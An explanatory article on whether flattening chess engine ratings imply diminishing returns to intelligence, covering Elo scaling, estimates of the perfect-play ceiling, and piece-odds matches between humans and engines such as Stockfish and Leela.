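# Do chess rating plateaus show diminishing returns to intelligence?

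## What is the argument from chess, and what does a chess rating measure?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years no human could match the best engines. Engines have kept improving since, but their ratings have risen in roughly equal steps while the computing power behind them multiplied. Some writers take this as evidence about intelligence in general. They argue that if an enormous increase in thinking power brings only a modest improvement at chess, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might gain less from its extra intelligence than people expect. Others reply that the evidence concerns only chess, or only the chess rating system.

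Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the clearest version of the argument in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He was disputing the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965, in which a machine smarter than any person could design better machines, and the process would soon produce machines far more intelligent than people. In the first post of the series, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten argued that growth in machine intelligence would not become literally infinite. Very fast exponential growth was still possible, and in the second post he used chess to cast doubt on that too.

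Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and got a nearly straight line. Computing capacity had grown exponentially over the same decades, and algorithms had improved at a similar pace, so exponential growth in these inputs had produced "merely linear improvement" in ratings. If designing machines is like playing chess in this respect, smarter machines would improve their successors by too little to sustain an intelligence explosion, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. Felten did not claim to know that the two are alike, but his background in computational complexity theory (the study of how much more one can achieve as computing resources grow) made the idea seem "very plausible" to him. He thought the burden of proof lay with the people predicting an explosion.

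### What the rating measures

The vertical axis of Felten's graph was the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number for playing strength, estimated from results, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. Count a win as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player should on average take this share of the points:

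$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

This share is the expected score. For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, so $E$ is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a lead of 400 points, $10^{-400/400}$ is 0.1, so $E$ is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which leaves about 9% for the opponent. The score ratio is one share divided by the other, here exactly 10 to 1. For a lead of $d$ points the ratio is $10^{d/400}$, so every further 400 points multiplies it by ten, and a lead of 800 points gives 100 to 1.

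Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions. Zero is therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to call a player rated 3000 twice as good as one rated 1500. The rating also measures how reliably one player beats another, not how much better their moves are. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo for AI coding agents partly for this reason. One of its examples is the puzzle of fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Raising the sum from 1 to 2 is trivial, while raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. In an Elo contest, 2.635 beats 2.634, and a contestant who always won by that margin would have an unlimited rating lead.

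Chess engines look ahead through possible moves and replies, and evaluate the positions they reach. Each extra move they look ahead multiplies the work, which could explain why equal steps in rating would take exponentially more computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simplified case. With ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Real engines skip most of these branches and spend some of their effort on judging positions better, but the work still multiplies with each extra move. If each extra move added about the same number of rating points, Felten's straight line would follow.

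Improvement at chess has a limit, at least in principle. Chess is a finite game with no dice or hidden cards, so every position has a definite result if both sides choose their best moves. Perfect play means never making a move that worsens that result. No engine can improve on perfect play, so there is a rating ceiling, the highest rating a perfect player could reach under given test conditions.

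### Three claims that people run together

"Chess shows diminishing returns" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Felten claims that returns to the inputs are logarithmic, so each equal step in performance requires a fixed multiple of the inputs needed for the one before. The idea is older than his posts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described the "intelligence fizzle", the position that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for linear gains. He presented it as one stance among several and defended the opposite one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued that belief in runaway self-improvement rests on undersupported assumptions about growth. A published *Summary* of that paper lists chess and the board game Go among the evidence, and contrasts linear gains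 in such tasks with a roughly 33-million-fold increase in the number of transistors on the best chips over fifty years.

The ceiling claim is that improvement eventually stops, and its supporters point to flattening ratings and the many draws between top engines. Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years. A commenter on the essay *Why I'm sceptical of foom* ("foom" is slang for sudden runaway self-improvement) raised the same idea. The commenter would not have been surprised if Magnus Carlsen, who holds the highest rating a human has reached, were closer in Elo to an unlimited superintelligence than to a median human, because more intelligence doesn't help once a player has solved chess. But the commenter doubted that this generalises to real-world domains. So people on both sides of the superintelligence argument accept that chess has a ceiling.

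Another claim is that even far superior play cannot overcome a large enough material deficit. In the online discussion of the same essay, another commenter asked whether any chess program could beat an average player who has an extra queen or two, and concluded that some losses are inevitable whatever the loser does. Chess players usually create such an imbalance by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game starts, a handicap called "odds".

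One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained neural networks of different sizes to play Connect Four, a game that computers can play perfectly. Ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training computation until play was perfect, and then went flat. So the game has both logarithmic returns and a ceiling, but nobody could have worked out the height of the ceiling from the slope of the line. The handicap claim is even less closely tied to the other two. A player in a lost position depends on the opponent's mistakes, and games from level positions give only indirect evidence of how many mistakes a weaker player makes when a queen ahead.

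### A straight line or an exponential curve?

Felten's readers immediately noticed a problem with the logarithmic claim, which Felten addressed in *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Exponentiating every Elo rating produces a new scale, "ExpElo", which gives exactly the same predictions using the ratio of two ratings as Elo does using their difference. But the straight line of historical growth in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo. Felten put that growth at about 50 Elo points a year. If the base is chosen so that the ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings equals the ratio of their expected scores, ExpElo grows by a third every year, doubling about every two and a half years. Felten conceded that no game result could distinguish between the two descriptions.

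Felten preferred Elo anyway, as the more natural measure of what people mean by intelligence at chess. Arpad Elo proposed the system long before anyone was arguing about superintelligence, so nobody picked the scale to get a particular answer about AI. Chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Equal rating gaps are convenient for organising human players, but that is weak evidence that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

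Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, takes the contrary view. In November 2025, in the TalkChess forum thread *The future of computer chess*, he answered the common complaint that exponential increases in resources produce only linear gains in rating. He pointed out that "a linear increase in elo is an exponential increase in results", since each additional 400 points multiplies the score ratio by 10. He guessed that speed and score ratio are close to proportional, perhaps with "some power involved".

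The historical data allow a check on that guess. Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for 31 data points, running from a 1957 program on an IBM mainframe to Komodo in 2019, over which computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points. (Felten's round numbers, 50 points a year against hardware growth of 60% a year, work out at nearly the same slope.) A lead of 242 points is a score ratio of $10^{242/400}$, or about 4 to 1. Since ten times the computing power multiplies the ratio by four, the ratio grows roughly as computing power to the 0.6. Applied to an engine playing an otherwise similar opponent, the slope gives this:

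| Computing power relative to opponent | Elo lead | Score ratio | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The same improvement looks steady in the second column, rapidly accelerating in the third and close to its limit in the fourth. Kaufman is right that the third column is as legitimate as the second. But even on that scale, which he prefers, chess shows diminishing returns in the economist's sense, because the exponent of 0.6 is less than 1. Going from 10 units of computing power to 100 adds less to the ratio per unit than going from 1 to 10. For the ratio to grow in direct proportion to computing power, the rating would have to rise by 400 points with each tenfold increase, or about 120 with each doubling.

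A very simple contest produces that figure of 400. Two players draw random numbers, one drawing $n$ and the other $m$, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability $n/(n+m)$, and the score ratio is $n$ to $m$. Ten times the draws gives ten times the ratio, which is 400 Elo points. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for independent attempts at any task, whatever the (continuous) distribution of their quality. The score ratio here is exactly proportional to effort, yet a graph of Elo against the logarithm of effort is a straight line, as it is for chess. A straight line therefore doesn't show diminishing returns, though its slope might.

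The slope varies from game to game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 500 Elo points in Hex, a connection game without draws. That is an exponent of about 1.25, so on the score-ratio scale, returns in Hex increase until play is perfect. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for the board games Connect Four and Pentago, close to the figure for chess. Straight lines also appear outside board games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits one to agents that never play each other. It compares their scores in the same environment and counts the agent with the higher score as the winner.

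The 0.6 for chess is a rough average over sixty years and shouldn't be relied on heavily. Individual programs' ratings typically differ from the regression line by about 180 points. Software also improved alongside hardware, so a regression on computing power alone will attribute some of the gains from software to hardware. John Kominek, posting later in the TalkChess thread, reported experiments that fixed how many positions the engine Stockfish could examine per move and then doubled the number. The largest gain from one doubling was about 100 points for an early version and about 320 for Stockfish 16, which came when Stockfish 16 could examine very few positions. Kominek agreed with Kaufman that 400 points means 10 to 1 by construction, but found no single conversion rate between speed and rating, and judged that software had contributed much more than speed.

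Large score ratios also need caution. Over the whole hundred-million-fold increase, the slope implies a lead of about 1,900 points, or a score ratio of nearly 70,000 to 1. Nobody has measured that ratio by playing the games. It comes from multiplying ratios along a chain of intermediate opponents, which works only if differences in skill add up as the formula assumes. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that these differences need not add up that way, even in games with a clear order of strength. Human chess sometimes lacks even a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites data in which A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but A is not the favourite against C.

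Sami Liedes, commenting under Felten's post, thought the dispute misguided. He argued that we can only rank players by strength, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its rate of growth is evidence of nothing. This goes slightly too far, since results also show how often one player beats another, and the 80% in the table would be 80% on any scale. But results don't show how much intelligence a given score represents. Felten, whose main evidence was a chess graph, conceded that Liedes was "arguably correct for chess", but said that other tasks have a clearer natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

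The choice of scale therefore settles little. On the ExpElo scale, Felten can no longer call the improvement "linear", so the graph alone no longer seems to show feeble returns. But changing the scale can't raise the ceiling, because the perfect player is the same on every scale, and it can't show whether designing machines resembles chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Neil Thompson of the 2022 chess study, argues that the measure has to depend on what someone wants the capability for. Expected score can't exceed 100%, so returns on that measure must eventually shrink in any game, while the underlying strength may have no such limit. A cheap smartphone can now beat the human world champion, so a faster computer is no use to someone who wants only that, but it is still useful to someone entering an engine championship.

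## How close are engines to perfect play, and what sets the ceiling?

The straight line of historical ratings joins different programs on different machines. The doubling tests that Kominek posted in November 2025 are a cleaner check on diminishing returns, because each curve keeps the program fixed and changes only how many positions it can search per move. Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish in games that began from Chess 324, a set of shuffled starting positions Larry Kaufman had proposed for engine tests. Kominek aligned the ratings with a list kept by CCRL, which has tested engines since 2005.

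The curves are S-shaped. The best gain per doubling was 100 points for the oldest version, 119, 150 and 229 for the three in the middle, and 320 for Stockfish 16. After its steepest point, each curve flattens towards a limit that Kominek puts very close to 4000. Early researchers took the whole relationship to be linear because their programs looked only eight or nine half-moves ahead, in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Fixed budgets stop an engine from saving time for hard moves. The work per position also changed by a factor of about two between versions, which affects comparisons between versions but not the shape of any one curve.

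Older tests gave similar results. In 2013, the engine Houdini 3 gained 303 points when it searched 4,000 positions a move instead of 2,000, but only 79 when it searched 4 million instead of 2 million. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, from August 2020, pitted Stockfish 8 against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines, then converted the computing budgets into the speeds of historical computers. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 on 2019 hardware and still reached Kasparov's 2850 at the speed of a 1994 desktop processor. It lost 550 points when computing power was cut roughly 1,500-fold, or about 170 points per tenfold cut. The historical data gave 242 points per tenfold increase, but software was also improving over that period.

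An engine's rating can also level off well short of the game's limit, so a flattening curve may reflect the limits of one program and be little evidence about chess itself. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network from scratch through self-play in two and a half days, then tested it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed search budget. At 100 searches per move, the program rated 2,456. Three successive tenfold increases in search added 469, 189 and 137 points, taking it to 3,251. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, so the difference between the last two gains may be chance, but the drop from 469 is not. Braun acknowledges that some of the drop may come from running up to 16 searches in parallel at the larger budgets. The final rating is roughly 400 points below the top of the scale Braun used for Stockfish 13.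 More training of the same kind hardly helped, and Braun expects that closing the gap would take a different training recipe.

### Why engine championships use lopsided openings

The best engines mostly draw from the normal starting position, so the leading event, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), prescribes the first moves. According to a report on its 2022 season published by the African Chess Confederation, engines had become so good that only heavily biased openings could separate them. These openings give one side a comfortable advantage, and the engines play each one twice, swapping sides. Sometimes the advantage is so large that each engine wins from the favoured side, and the two games cancel out. Players call such an opening "busted".

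The bias works because a draw in chess leaves a lot of slack. A player in a level position can make several slightly inferior moves and still hold. If the opening has already brought that player close to defeat, one small mistake may be enough to lose. These are the results of some of the 100-game finals that Stockfish won, as listed by Chessdom, with the rating lead that each score implies:

| Season | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Implied Elo lead |
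|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (2019) | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 31 |
| 21 (2021) | Leela Chess Zero | 19 | 74 | 7 | 42 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

Draws in TCEC finals fell from 81 to 36 in under seven years, while the engines grew stronger. Stronger engines should draw more, so the most likely explanation is that the openings became sharper. The draw rate therefore depends largely on the organisers' choice of openings, and it is a poor guide to how close the engines are to perfect play. In the more recent TCEC Cup final of November 2026, Stockfish beat Leela by five wins to four, with 15 draws.

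Most of the decisive games in these finals also cancel out, because each engine wins with the better side of the same opening. The engines almost never lose from that side. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that an engine won both games of a pair in a final for the first time in a long while, but only because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably through a bug.

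Correspondence chess is played without the artificial bias, and players can take days over a move and consult engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship final outright in 2022, but the 31st ended with three joint champions and the 33rd, which finished in 2025, with ten. A tie doesn't tell us exactly how many games were drawn, but a ten-way tie for first is unlikely if many games have a winner.

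### Estimates of the ceiling

Felten reported in 2018 that Ken Regan's research put perfect play at around 3600, the lowest of the well-known estimates. A reader who commented on a later ChessBase article had estimated about 3800 in 2010 by extrapolating the rise in draws as engines got stronger and had more time. That reader now thinks 3700 may be closer.

*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) predicts that "nobody or nothing" will ever pass 4000. Friedel reasons that chess is a draw with best play, so a sufficiently strong player can always force a draw. This is a good argument that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Two players who always draw with each other have equal ratings, but those ratings could be any number. The number depends on how often such players beat weaker opponents, and Friedel offers only a personal estimate of that.

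Kominek says the rating ceiling depends on the test. Kominek puts it near 4000 for the Chess 324 positions and thinks another poster's suggestion of 4500 may be reasonable for a set of deliberately unbalanced openings. CCRL's main list uses balanced openings, so its ceiling is lower. By this account, much of the difference between estimates of 3600 and 4500 could come from test conditions, because unbalanced openings let a better player turn a small advantage into wins.

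Felten's January 2018 forecast that ratings would probably "flatline within a few years" depended on the low figure for the ceiling, 3600. Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero, the self-taught program from Google's DeepMind, at perhaps 3500, with growth of 50 points a year. But ratings kept rising. In 2021 the Stockfish developers measured version 14 as at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a top engine in 2016, which is about 80 points a year. At that average pace, Stockfish gained about 280 of those points after Felten's post, more than the 200 that a ceiling of 3600 allowed.

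Stockfish's developers reported gains of up to 50 Elo points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, each measured against the previous major version. Chessdom's review of season 28 also found each season's Stockfish "palpably stronger" than the last. These gains are modest, since a 46-point lead means an expected score of 57% and the "up to" figures come from the most favourable tests, but they are not a plateau. Felten's forecast may hold up better for long games from balanced openings, where draws hide most of what the engines have gained since.

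The highest number on a rating list doesn't settle whether engines can reach 4000. Nine months before Friedel declared that rating unreachable, CCRL (2025) published a list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start, with the engine Torch at 4090 and Stockfish 17.1 at 4081. But Friedel meant the scale used for human players, to which engines are connected only through long chains of intermediate opponents. The CCRL ratings came from fast games within one pool of programs. The zero point of any such list is arbitrary, so a 4090 on one list and a 3600 on another may describe the same strength.

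### Felten's error-rate bound

Felten also had a way to bound the distance to perfect play without a rating list. It uses only how often a player makes an error, meaning any departure from perfect play.

1. Suppose Alice errs on 1% of her moves and makes 50 moves a game. On average she makes one error every two games.
2. At least half of her games then contain no error. If several errors fall in the same game, even more of the others are clean.
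3. Against a perfect player, Alice averages half a point in her clean games. At worst she loses all the rest, so she scores at least 25%.
4. A score of 25% corresponds to a deficit of 191 points, which Felten rounds to 200. The perfect player can't be further ahead than that.

The third step doesn't require chess to be a draw. If White could force a win, Alice would win her clean games as White and lose them as Black, which still averages half a point. The bound is also slightly loose. If errors are independent, $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, of games are clean, and the deficit shrinks to about 145 points. For AlphaZero, which is 100 points below Regan's ceiling, the same reasoning gives an expected score of 36% and so error-free play in about 72% of games.

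The weakest part of Felten's argument is the assumption that Alice has a fixed 1% error rate, because that rate depends on the positions she faces. A level position often offers several moves that preserve the draw. Some lead to endings that anyone could draw, and others to complicated positions where only one reply avoids a loss. A perfect opponent who knew Alice's habits could keep choosing the complicated positions. If that raised her error rate to 3%, the share of games she plays without an error would fall to 22%, and her rating deficit would grow from 145 points to about 365. Engines tuned to exploit human errors already do something like this.

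Two players can both play perfectly and still have different ratings. One might choose at random among the moves that keep the draw, and so let weaker opponents draw. Another might always choose moves that are hard to answer. Neither would ever make an error, and they would always draw against each other from a drawn position, but the second would score far better against everyone else. The second kind of player sets the rating ceiling, and estimates of that ceiling based on error rates in ordinary games will tend to be too low.

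An engine's error rate is hard to measure. Computer-generated tables list the true result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, but with more pieces on the board we can only check an engine against other engines, which may make the same mistakes. A correspondence master commenting under Felten's post suggested testing engines on seven-piece positions without access to the tables and counting how often they go wrong. That would give true error rates, though only for endgames.

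### Longer games, higher ceilings

Kominek argues that the ceiling exists because chess games are fairly short. Once two engines err only about once in 1,000 moves, most of their games contain no errors and end in draws. Kominek imagines games a million moves long, in which an oracle that knows the true result of every position declares the first engine to make a mistake the loser. With games like these, there would be room for many more rating classes above today's best engines.

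A small calculation shows how much length matters. Suppose a player errs with probability $p$ on each move, independently, and the first error loses. The chance of getting through $n$ moves cleanly is $c=(1-p)^n$. Against a perfect opponent the player draws the clean games and loses the others, for an expected score of $c/2$. The rating deficit is therefore

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{2-c}{c}$$

If a player makes one error per 1,000 moves and games last 50 moves, $c$ is 0.951, the player scores 47.6%, and the deficit is 17 points. If games last 10,000 moves, the player can expect to make ten errors per game, $c$ falls to about 0.000045, and the deficit is about 1,860 points. The table also includes a player who errs a tenth as often.

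| Moves per game | Deficit with one error in 1,000 moves | Deficit with one error in 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 259 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 1,860 | 259 |

A tenfold reduction in errors narrows the gap to perfect play by 15 points in 50-move games, a difference that would take thousands of games to detect, and by about 1,600 points in 10,000-move games. Someone looking only at the 50-move ratings would conclude that further skill makes almost no difference. Real engine games are near the short end of this range. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives an average of 81.7 moves, and at that length the less accurate player would trail perfect play by 27 points.

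If the two fallible players met directly in 10,000-move games, almost every game would have a loser, and the player who errs ten times as often would err first in about ten of every eleven games. That 10 to 1 score ratio corresponds to a gap of 400 points, which is well below 1,600 but still far more than 15. Rating differences don't add up in this game, so neither player has a single true distance from the ceiling.

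The calculation also assumes that every error is punished, but fallible opponents often miss their chance or give the advantage back later, and a long game leaves more time for them to do so. Its assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Real errors cluster, because a player who has misunderstood a position will probably go wrong in it repeatedly. If the less accurate player's errors came in bursts of ten, a 10,000-move game would contain one burst on average, and the deficit would be about 260 points instead of 1,860.

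None of this shows that the activities people care about resemble the 10,000-move game. Many real tasks, like chess, are short and have a best possible result. A reader of Felten's post pointed out that image recognition scores are also bounded, and that progress on them slows as only the hard cases remain. If a system labels 99.9% of photographs correctly, its successor can improve on that by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however intelligent it is. If most valuable work consists of separate tasks like that, the flat part of the chess curve represents it fairly.

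## Can a much better player overcome a large handicap?

Engine ratings come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. Conflicts outside chess are rarely so even, and some writers on AI argue that a less intelligent side with enough extra resources will win. They are responding to people like Robert Miles, an AI safety video maker who compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

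In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed to test whether it could still win. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3549. With equal pieces, that gap would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

| Stockfish plays without | Games | titotal's results | Plausible long-run win rate |
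|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins | 56% to nearly 100% |
| Both bishops | 4 | 2 wins | 7% to 93% |
| One rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw | under 11% |

The 95% confidence intervals in the last column assume the games were independent, which isn't quite true because titotal was learning along the way. The headline rates of 90%, 50% and 2% are therefore rough, but an 1100-rated player with an extra queen clearly beats Stockfish more often than not. With only an extra knight, titotal lost every game.

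titotal's method with the extra queen was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Players commonly count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full army is worth 39 points and one without its queen 30. After trading off all the knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18. A 30% advantage has become 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although it is nominally worth only a point less. It starts the game shut in a corner, and by the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

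titotal didn't think the 30% figure would carry over to a fight with an AI. Human generals have won battles while far more outnumbered than that, and secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But the imbalance could also be far larger than a queen, if people caught a hostile AI while it still depended on them for electricity and servers.

Sanders, in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, used arithmetic to reach a similar conclusion. Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. But he put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points. Losing a queen should then lower AlphaZero's rating by roughly 2,000 points, to 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat it. Sanders took this to show that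 superintelligence "is not omnipotence".

However, the rating gap that an extra piece can make up for depends on how strong the weaker player is. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master (usually rated about 2400), about 600 when Kaufman plays students rated 1800, and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds, since weak players soon lose the extra material. As a child, titotal used to lose to a much stronger father even with an extra queen, so the queen was worth little to a player who didn't yet know how to use it.

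### Why Stockfish plays these positions badly

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies it can find. This works well from a level position. When it is a queen down, however, every move loses against the strongest replies, so perfect play gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Stockfish would do better to choose moves that a fallible opponent will probably answer wrongly, but it has no estimate of which those are. It will reject a trap that nine amateurs in ten would fall into if the correct reply leaves it slightly worse off than a duller move would. One reader of titotal's post noticed the same habit in endgames, where Stockfish moves its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, so the king doesn't help with the defence.

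Engines also have little experience of such positions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network evaluates positions and proposes moves for a search to examine. Its developers found that ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were removed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a network without its bishops seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weak pawns that the bishops would normally have protected.

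The developers first tried a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the handicap versions relied on contempt alone for their first year. This was not enough against grandmasters. In March 2024, David Navara, playing with an extra knight, beat Leela with six wins, two losses and two draws.

Volunteers then retrained the network itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they used games in which the contempt version, a knight down, played an engine that imitated strong humans. The new network scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The best earlier result at that handicap and speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero,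 2025) reports that in December 2024 Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game, drew seven and lost six.

Beyond a certain point, the handicap versions of Leela played worse the longer they searched. Leela's search repeatedly runs through possible lines of play, choosing a reply for the opponent each time. Early on it tries several plausible replies, but later it concentrates on the one that has turned out best for the opponent. A long search therefore assumes a nearly perfect opponent and, like Stockfish, rejects traps that a weaker player might fall into.

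The remedy that Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed was to freeze the mix of replies after a set number of tries. Suppose seven of the first ten tries went to a natural-looking capture and three to the correct defence. The search then goes on choosing the capture 70% of the time, however badly it turns out for the opponent, while it analyses Leela's own moves more and more deeply. Joshi tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

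| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the number of positions searched from 800 to 20,000 lowered the share of wins from 35% to 25%. The search relied on a mistaken assumption about the opponent, and searching more applied that mistake more thoroughly, so the drop is not strong evidence for the sceptics. Once Joshi corrected the assumption, the same extra computing power was very useful. The change added about 150 rating points against humans online.

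### How far the threshold has moved

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an event on 29 November 2025 in which strong players at a Jerusalem chess club played Leela over the internet, with prize money for wins and draws. In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321 with the rook missing. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes for the whole game), with up to a dozen games running at once on one graphics card. Many of the players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so 2321 may be too low.

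Far stronger players also lose when they have less time. Leela, playing without a rook, won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world. Nakamura lost at blitz by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and by 9½ to 4½ with an extra rook. He drew a match with an extra queen in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

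In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman gave the human players an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records more than 400 further games. Several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong won the prize. He lost the first day but finished ahead 20 to 14 overall. On 21 March a new challenge opened in which Leela starts without both knights.

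These results undercut titotal's experiment as a measure of what intelligence can overcome. Stockfish was far superior in ordinary chess but nearly helpless without a queen, largely because of what its developers had built it to do. A rough calculation from titotal's 90% score puts Stockfish without a queen at a rating of about 700. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, scored 94% against Leela without a queen. That puts Leela at about 2000 with the same piece missing, before Joshi's improvement. Benjamin had only ten minutes a game plus three seconds a move, which inflates Leela's estimated rating by perhaps a few hundred points, but not by the 1,300 that separate the two engines.

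The same record also supports Sanders's conclusion, though. A grandmaster with an extra queen and ten minutes to think still wins nearly every game. Benjamin scored 28% with an extra rook, and with an extra knight he won one game in 77. So for a player of that strength, the threshold lay between a rook and a queen. Larger handicaps help much weaker players too. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. After a few trades, Leela had too few pieces left to set traps.

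Thinking time also shifts the threshold. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results are weak evidence because elementary oversights are so common at that speed. Kaufman replied that a bot's rating would be "several hundred elo lower" in long games. The Jerusalem report estimates the difference at about 600 points for the rook handicap. Later in the same thread, Kaufman (2025) reported that Benjamin had played Leela again in January 2025, with Leela starting without a knight. This time they had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, and Benjamin led 4 to 3 with one game left. His score had risen from 10% to 57%, equivalent to a gain of over 400 rating points, though seven games is a small sample.

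The Jerusalem report estimates that, in long games, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. These thresholds will probably keep moving. A TalkChess post quoted by Ajedrecista (2025) says the Leela team expects Leela to eventually beat top humans in long games without a rook, though it can't yet. Results from casual online games deserve more caution than those from organised matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people may stop playing once they start winning and may copy Leela's fast pace, both of which would make Leela look stronger.

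### Two predictions, and the evidence from Go

In the discussion of titotal's post, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the handicap needed to equalise a game must shrink as both sides approach perfect play. Far below the rating ceiling, two players can differ so much in skill that it may take several pieces to make up the difference. Near the ceiling, the gap in skill can only be small, but losing a knight is still the same loss of material.

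Kaufman's figures fit this, since an extra knight makes up for a far larger rating gap between masters than between children. People also had to play very accurately in Jerusalem to keep their advantage. No one beat Leela there with an accuracy below 97% on the measure used by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 92%. But the point applies only when both sides are near a ceiling, so it offers little reassurance to a weaker side that is far below one.

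Gwern also predicted that a handicap would help the weaker player less in Go than in chess. In Go, the weaker player's handicap is extra stones placed on the board before the game begins. Go has a larger board and longer games, so Gwern expected the better player to have more time to recover through a series of slightly better moves.

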